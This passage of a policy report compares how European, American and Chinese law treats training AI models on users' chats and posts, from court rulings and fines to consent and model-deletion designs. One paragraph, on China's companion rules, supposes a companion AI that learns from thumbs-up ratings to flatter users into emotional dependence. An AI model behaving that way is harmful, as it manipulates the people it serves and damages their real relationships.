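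The court ruled for Meta on May 23, four days before the start of training. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that finds the decision convincing, reports that the training complied with both the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. A commercial purpose can therefore pass the first step of the test.

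The decision also covered sensitive data. A social network's operator can train directly on health information that users share there, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

The ruling is good evidence that a European court will accept training with an opt-out default, but weaker evidence that one will accept training on chats. The court applied the standards of urgent proceedings, and according to Freshfields, its reasoning was about public data. A user who asks Meta AI about a rash has told only Meta, unlike someone who posts about an illness on a public profile. A provider could reply that chatbot users deal with the company directly and can see its notices. That would help justify training on the users' own data, but not on what they type about other people.

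The ruling left users in the training data unless they objected, so the two-thirds of German users who had opposed the training in noyb's survey had to file their own objections to be excluded.

X, another social network, gave in much sooner. In August 2024, the Irish commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. By then, no regulator had fined X, and no court had ruled on whether the training was lawful.

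### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against ChatGPT. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and given users a way to opt out of training. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on April 11.

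On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also objected to the company's privacy notice, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report the breach to the Garante or run an earlier information campaign.

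On March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's decision for reasons concerning which country's regulator was entitled to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its case a few weeks earlier, in January, but did not decide it until November.

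The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 15, and that only continuing ones fell to Ireland's regulator. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante should therefore have sent the case to Ireland.

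The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction, so it did not find that OpenAI's training was lawful. PPC Land points out that the timing and order of a company's corporate steps can determine whether a fine of millions is upheld. A company under investigation could respond by setting up in the country whose regulator it prefers.

When the court announced its ruling, the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The short ban had a more lasting effect than the fine, because it prompted the opt-out that still determines whose chats OpenAI may use.

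### A change to the GDPR that has not passed

"Digital Omnibus" is the name of two packages of EU amendments. One changes the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026, while the other, which would change the GDPR, is still a proposal in late 2026.

The European Commission's version of the data package included a new Article 88c that let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their minds by October 21, when they agreed on a negotiating position in the Council of the EU. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as a simplification.

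The Council's text would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI models on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission. Agreement may be difficult, since the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

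The privacy group noyb opposes the change, and its *AI* (2026) describes it as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates massive loopholes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also expects the Council's position to weaken data protection. But Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting Article 88c, along with an exception for sensitive data that incidentally ends up in training material. A developer that collects millions of texts can't avoid every mention of someone's illness, so without such an exception it could break the law by accident.

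The change would probably affect companies' legal risk more than the contents of their training sets. Cornelißen notes that providers already rely on legitimate interests and that the dispute is over whether the law allows it. OpenAI and Google would have a firmer legal basis for what they already do. A cautious company that has kept European chats out of training might start including them.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position also keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. This could matter as much for chats, because a provider could more easily argue under a narrower definition that de-identified conversations fall outside the law. A chat without a name can still count as personal data under the existing definition if its details identify someone.

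### American warnings and deletion orders

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a February 2024 blog post, it warned that companies could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly and retroactively changed their terms to allow AI training on data they already held. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the maker of the reading program Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then applied a looser policy to data it had already collected.

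GitHub's and Anthropic's changes of default don't fit the FTC's warning well, because both companies announced them before they took effect. A resumed Claude chat comes closest, because one new message can make years-old messages eligible for training, though the user would have seen the new terms before sending it.

The FTC can also make companies delete data they misused and models they built with it. The FTC said Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

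The case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, is more relevant to chatbots because it concerned what people said to a machine. In 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and not fully honoring parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete certain recordings. The order also prohibited Amazon from creating or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. Unlike Everalbum, Amazon did not have to delete its models.

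A later FTC inquiry concerns children and teenagers. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and run chatbots that act as companions, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The same year, the FTC revised its rule on the online privacy of children under 13. A company now generally needs separate consent from a parent before it gives a child's personal information to another company to train AI. ChatGPT doesn't accept users under 13, so the revision matters more for toys and children's apps that send what a child says to an outside model provider.

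### State laws and bills in Congress

California's privacy law lets people stop a company from selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats does neither, so those users can't use this right to opt out of training. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. A Californian could therefore argue that a deletion request covers a trained model, but the amendment doesn't specify how a company could remove one person's information from the model.

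A Connecticut law is more specific about chatbots than AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Since July 2026, companies covered by the state's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. A company can comply by adding one sentence and does not have to offer an opt-out from training.

Bills in Congress would go much further. The AI CONSENT Act, introduced in 2024 by Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján, would have required companies to get express consent before training on people's data, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train on their personal data without express prior consent. That bill will lapse in January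 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The right to sue would give users more power over companies than the consent requirement alone. A privacy regulator with limited staff can pursue only a few companies, but millions of chatbot users could bring a class action. Companies would argue that the threat of enormous damages could stop them from training on useful data even when they had properly asked for consent.

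### China's separate-consent rule

China came closest to requiring consent for training on conversations. On December 27, 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Article 15 of the draft (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) prohibited providers from training models on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information unless the user gave separate consent or another law allowed it. Separate consent means the user agrees to this particular use, so accepting the general terms of service is not enough.

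The final rules are much narrower. The regulator and four other agencies published them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers now need separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the interaction data. The rules also exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, including customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

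| | December 2025 draft | Final rules, in force since July 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data that requires separate consent for training | All interaction data, and sensitive personal information | Interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
| Services | Those that imitate people and interact emotionally | Only those with continuing emotional interaction; work assistants and similar tools excluded |
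| User's control over stored chats | Delete | Copy and delete |

Suppose a man in Shanghai tells an AI companion about his depression and his favorite songs. The draft would have required the provider to get his separate consent to train on either. The final rules require it only for the depression, because Chinese law treats health information as sensitive. Dana's bank account number would also count as sensitive, but these rules wouldn't apply to it because a chatbot that helps her write to her landlord is not a companion. China's general privacy law already requires separate consent for sensitive information, so the final training rule adds little to existing law.

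Objections to the draft may explain why the regulator retreated. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* argues that feedback from real users is among the most valuable signals for improving a model, and that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. If that is right, very few users would agree when asked plainly.

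Unlike the draft, the final rules also prohibit services from pandering to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. This applies to the model's behavior, whatever data produced it. A provider that trained a companion on thumbs-up ratings could break this rule if the companion learned to flatter users, even if every user had consented to the training. The fines are small for a large company, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. In serious cases, the authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would hurt it far more.

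### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Example | Who is in the training data | Who does the work | Likely cost in model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Connecticut's rule for privacy notices | Almost the same people as before | Users, who have to read it and act | Almost none |
| Opt-out | Meta's objection process in Europe | Everyone except those who know and care enough to refuse | Users | Small in most cases |
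| Separate consent | China's rule for sensitive information | Only those who agree | The provider, which has to ask | Moderate; higher for small providers and rare subjects |
| Deletion of models | The Everalbum order | Nobody, once the model is gone | The regulator and the provider | Total for that model, until the provider retrains it |

The entries on quality are mostly inferences. No provider has published a comparison of models trained under different consent rules.

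Giving notice takes a company little effort, but it works only if users read it, and most of the Germans surveyed did not remember Meta's notice. A notice can still be useful to journalists, regulators and privacy groups, who read policies as part of their work and can publicize what they find. Regulators can also enforce it, because a company that says it doesn't train on chats and then trains on them has deceived its customers.

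Providers defend opt-outs as a fair compromise because people who object can refuse, while the model still learns from a broad range of users. The strongest evidence against this is that so few people know they can refuse. Privacy groups add that refusing does not affect models already trained. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring companies to ask every user for permission before any training, with no answer preselected.

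Requiring separate consent would probably still leave the largest providers with enough data, although the industry's main objection is that it would not. In the German survey, only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. If the same share of ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion daily messages came from people who had agreed, OpenAI would still have 175 million a day. Anthropic also trained its models up to Claude 4 without most consumer chats. At 7%, a start-up with 10,000 messages a day would have only 700 left, so a consent rule could protect large companies from new competitors.

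A better objection is that the users who opt in may not be representative. When nearly everyone is included, small differences between groups hardly matter. If 90% of teachers and 87% of nurses stay in, teachers are overrepresented by about 3% relative to nurses. If 5% of teachers and 2% of nurses opt in, the gap is still three percentage points, but each teacher is two and a half times as likely as each nurse to be in the data. A model trained on that data might serve nurses worse. Providers could pay people from underrepresented groups to take part, or offer them something else in return, as OpenAI does with free tokens for API customers. Payment would make consent less purely voluntary, but it would be more open than relying on a setting that most users have never seen.

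China's version of separate consent also requires the provider to find the sensitive passages. A filter that misses some would put the company in breach, while a cautious filter would also discard harmless text. A provider might find it easier to drop whole conversations about health, which would remove as many medical examples from the training data as Sealed Mode does.

Deleting a model is the only one of the four designs that can undo past training. It suits a case like Everalbum's, where a company built a specialized model from its own users' photos, much better than it suits a chatbot. If one user's letter was in the training data unlawfully, deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be out of proportion to the harm, and under the EDPB's opinion, regulators should consider proportionality and alternatives such as retraining. A regulator would also have to decide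 which later models to delete, because developers use existing models to write training examples for new ones.

The threat of deletion could still influence companies before they train a model, but only if they believe it. Suppose retraining would cost $200 million and a provider puts the chance of a deletion order at 1%. The expected cost is $2 million, which may be less than the conversations are worth to the company. At a 20% chance, the expected cost would be $40 million, and checking everyone's consent first would look cheap by comparison. The record so far suggests the lower figure is closer. In the cases described here, only Everalbum had to delete a model, and a court overturned the one European fine over ChatGPT's launch.
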